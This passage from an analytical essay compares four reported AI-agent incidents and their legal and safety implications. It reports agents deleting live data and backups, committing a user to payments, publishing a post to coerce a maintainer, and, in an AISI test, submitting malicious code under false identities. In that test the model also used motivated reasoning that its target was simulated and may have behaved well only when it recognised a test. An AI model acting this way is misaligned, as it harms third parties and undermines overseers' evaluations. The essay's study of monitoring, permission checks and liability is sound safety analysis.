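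They then added a section telling it not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even 3% is too high for an attack on a stranger. Operators usually give such instructions in the prompt, though, not in a summary. A sentence in a model's context can state a permission but cannot enforce it. Software that refused to create accounts or submit code outside a listed project would have worked however the model interpreted the sentence.

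The check's timing also matters. XenoSpectrum reports that models that recognised the harm early attacked less often, but almost never stopped once they had begun. A check on creating an account would therefore be more useful than one on the final submission, provided that the request made clear what the account was for. Otherwise, "Create an account on a code-sharing site?" would look harmless in a project that involves code.

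#### What a penalty would have counted

A penalty based on the attack's result would be almost zero because the maintainer refused. To discourage the attempt, the penalty has to be based on a forecast of the harm. Suppose a successful attack would do harm worth 1,000, the maintainer had a 5% chance of approving the code, and solving the challenge this way has an expected reward of 10. The expected harm is 50, which outweighs the reward, so the agent should leave the maintainer alone. But if the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the maintainer is simulated, it counts an expected harm of only 5, and attacking scores better than doing nothing.

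Mythos 5 made errors of this sort. It often said its target was part of the exercise, but its reasons didn't support the claim. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They describe this as likely "motivated reasoning". Errors with this bias would lower a penalty when the agent had found a harmful way to finish its task.

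Someone other than the acting agent should therefore estimate the harm. The replays suggest one inexpensive method: before each risky call, ask a separate copy of the model directly whether the call would cause harm. When its summary contained enough evidence, Mythos 5 could answer that an attack would hurt a real person even while it was carrying out the attack. But the copy would be unreliable when evidence was scarce, because Mythos 5 also gave invalid justifications when asked directly.

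It is unclear how far newer models have solved the problem. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in the 100 scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 attempted it in 0.3% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement. However, the newer Anthropic models also recognised alignment tests more often, and AISI's researchers could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently if it believed they were real.

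#### Who would have paid

Negligence requires an injury, so the refusal probably prevented any claim for damages. If the code had spread and harmed the project's users, a claim would first have been made against AISI, which ran the agents, opened the internet connection and had no monitoring designed for the test. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research called the experiment reasonable practice but thought purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start.

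AISI could have replied that it had not anticipated an agent that would deceive strangers. If the harm is described narrowly, that reply has some force for what happened in July. It would have little force for a tester who repeated the set-up after AISI published its report in August. A plaintiff could also sue Anthropic over the model's training, but would have to address AISI's deliberate decision to turn off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber operations.

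### Where the answers differ

The table summarizes the answers. No permission request is known to have stopped any of these agents, so the permission row gives the request that a system checking each call would probably have displayed.

| | PocketOS | Davos | Shambaugh | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow view: when the action ended | With the deletion call | With the agent's last message about the deal | When the post went online | With the last call of the run |
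| Extended view: when it ended | Up to nine seconds later | When the deal existed, or when someone paid | No clear end while people read the post | With the last call, as no attack succeeded |
| Fine-grained view: the action that mattered | Deleting live data and its backups | Committing the user to pay | Trying to coerce a maintainer | Submitting malicious code under false identities |
| Free-choice rule | Nobody came in between | The deal does not break the link | Misled readers do not break the link | A deceived approval would not have broken it |
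| Permission request | Delete this volume? | Send this email? | Publish this post? | Create this account? Submit this code? |
| Impact penalty | High on the facts, tiny if the agent guessed wrong | Zero unless the simulation includes promises | Depends on which readers and reactions it includes | High in a sound forecast, almost zero by result |
| Where liability would probably start | PocketOS, with claims against its suppliers | The user, under contract law | The operator | AISI, if there had been harm |

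The first two rows differ noticeably only for Davos and Shambaugh. In the Davos case, the difference has no practical consequence, because the user needs to know when the deal became binding, and contract law determines that. In Shambaugh's case, the difference affects how we judge the operator. Someone who leaves a harmful post online has failed to limit the damage. That failure is easier to assess if the action ended on the known date of publication than if it is treated as the sixth day of an action with no end.

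The fine-grained row shows why the permission requests would have been uninformative. In all four incidents, the obvious description of the call was something AI agents legitimately do every day. Whether or not each description refers to a separate action, the request has to include the description that could make someone refuse. For PocketOS, software could have found that description in Railway's records, but for the sponsorship and the blog post it would have had to interpret the text.

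None of the people who came between a call and its effect clearly broke the causal link between them, partly because these agents asked people for things or misled them. Hart and Honoré's rule would matter more if a businessman had paid for something nobody requested, or if a maintainer had knowingly released the malicious code. The rule gives an answer that seems wrong only in the case of the false quotations, where the law has a second test it can apply.

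The penalty row varies most. In the PocketOS and AISI incidents, the size of the penalty depends on whether the calculation includes the agent's own beliefs. In the Davos incident, it depends on whether a debt counts as a change in the world, and in the Shambaugh incident, on whose reactions the designer simulates. A theory of where actions end would not make these choices about what to measure any easier.

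The views agree that in every incident the agent's output was complete before the harm occurred, or would have occurred, and that holding back the output would have prevented the harm. Someone who thinks the attack on Shambaugh lasted for weeks can still accept that the best time to stop it was before publication. Until Railway added its delay, harm like that at PocketOS could be stopped only before the agent's output was sent.

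Liability is decided differently, because it depends mainly on who could have taken a precaution and what they had authorised. The evidence on authorisation is best for the AISI test, because the institute has described its own settings and mistakes. For the other three incidents, an investigator would want PocketOS's written rules and the recorded purpose of the token, the Davos user's instructions about money, and the messages that Rathbun's operator sent before and after the post. If those messages showed that the operator had read the post on the first day and told the agent to carry on, the operator would be answerable for a decision and not just for inattention.
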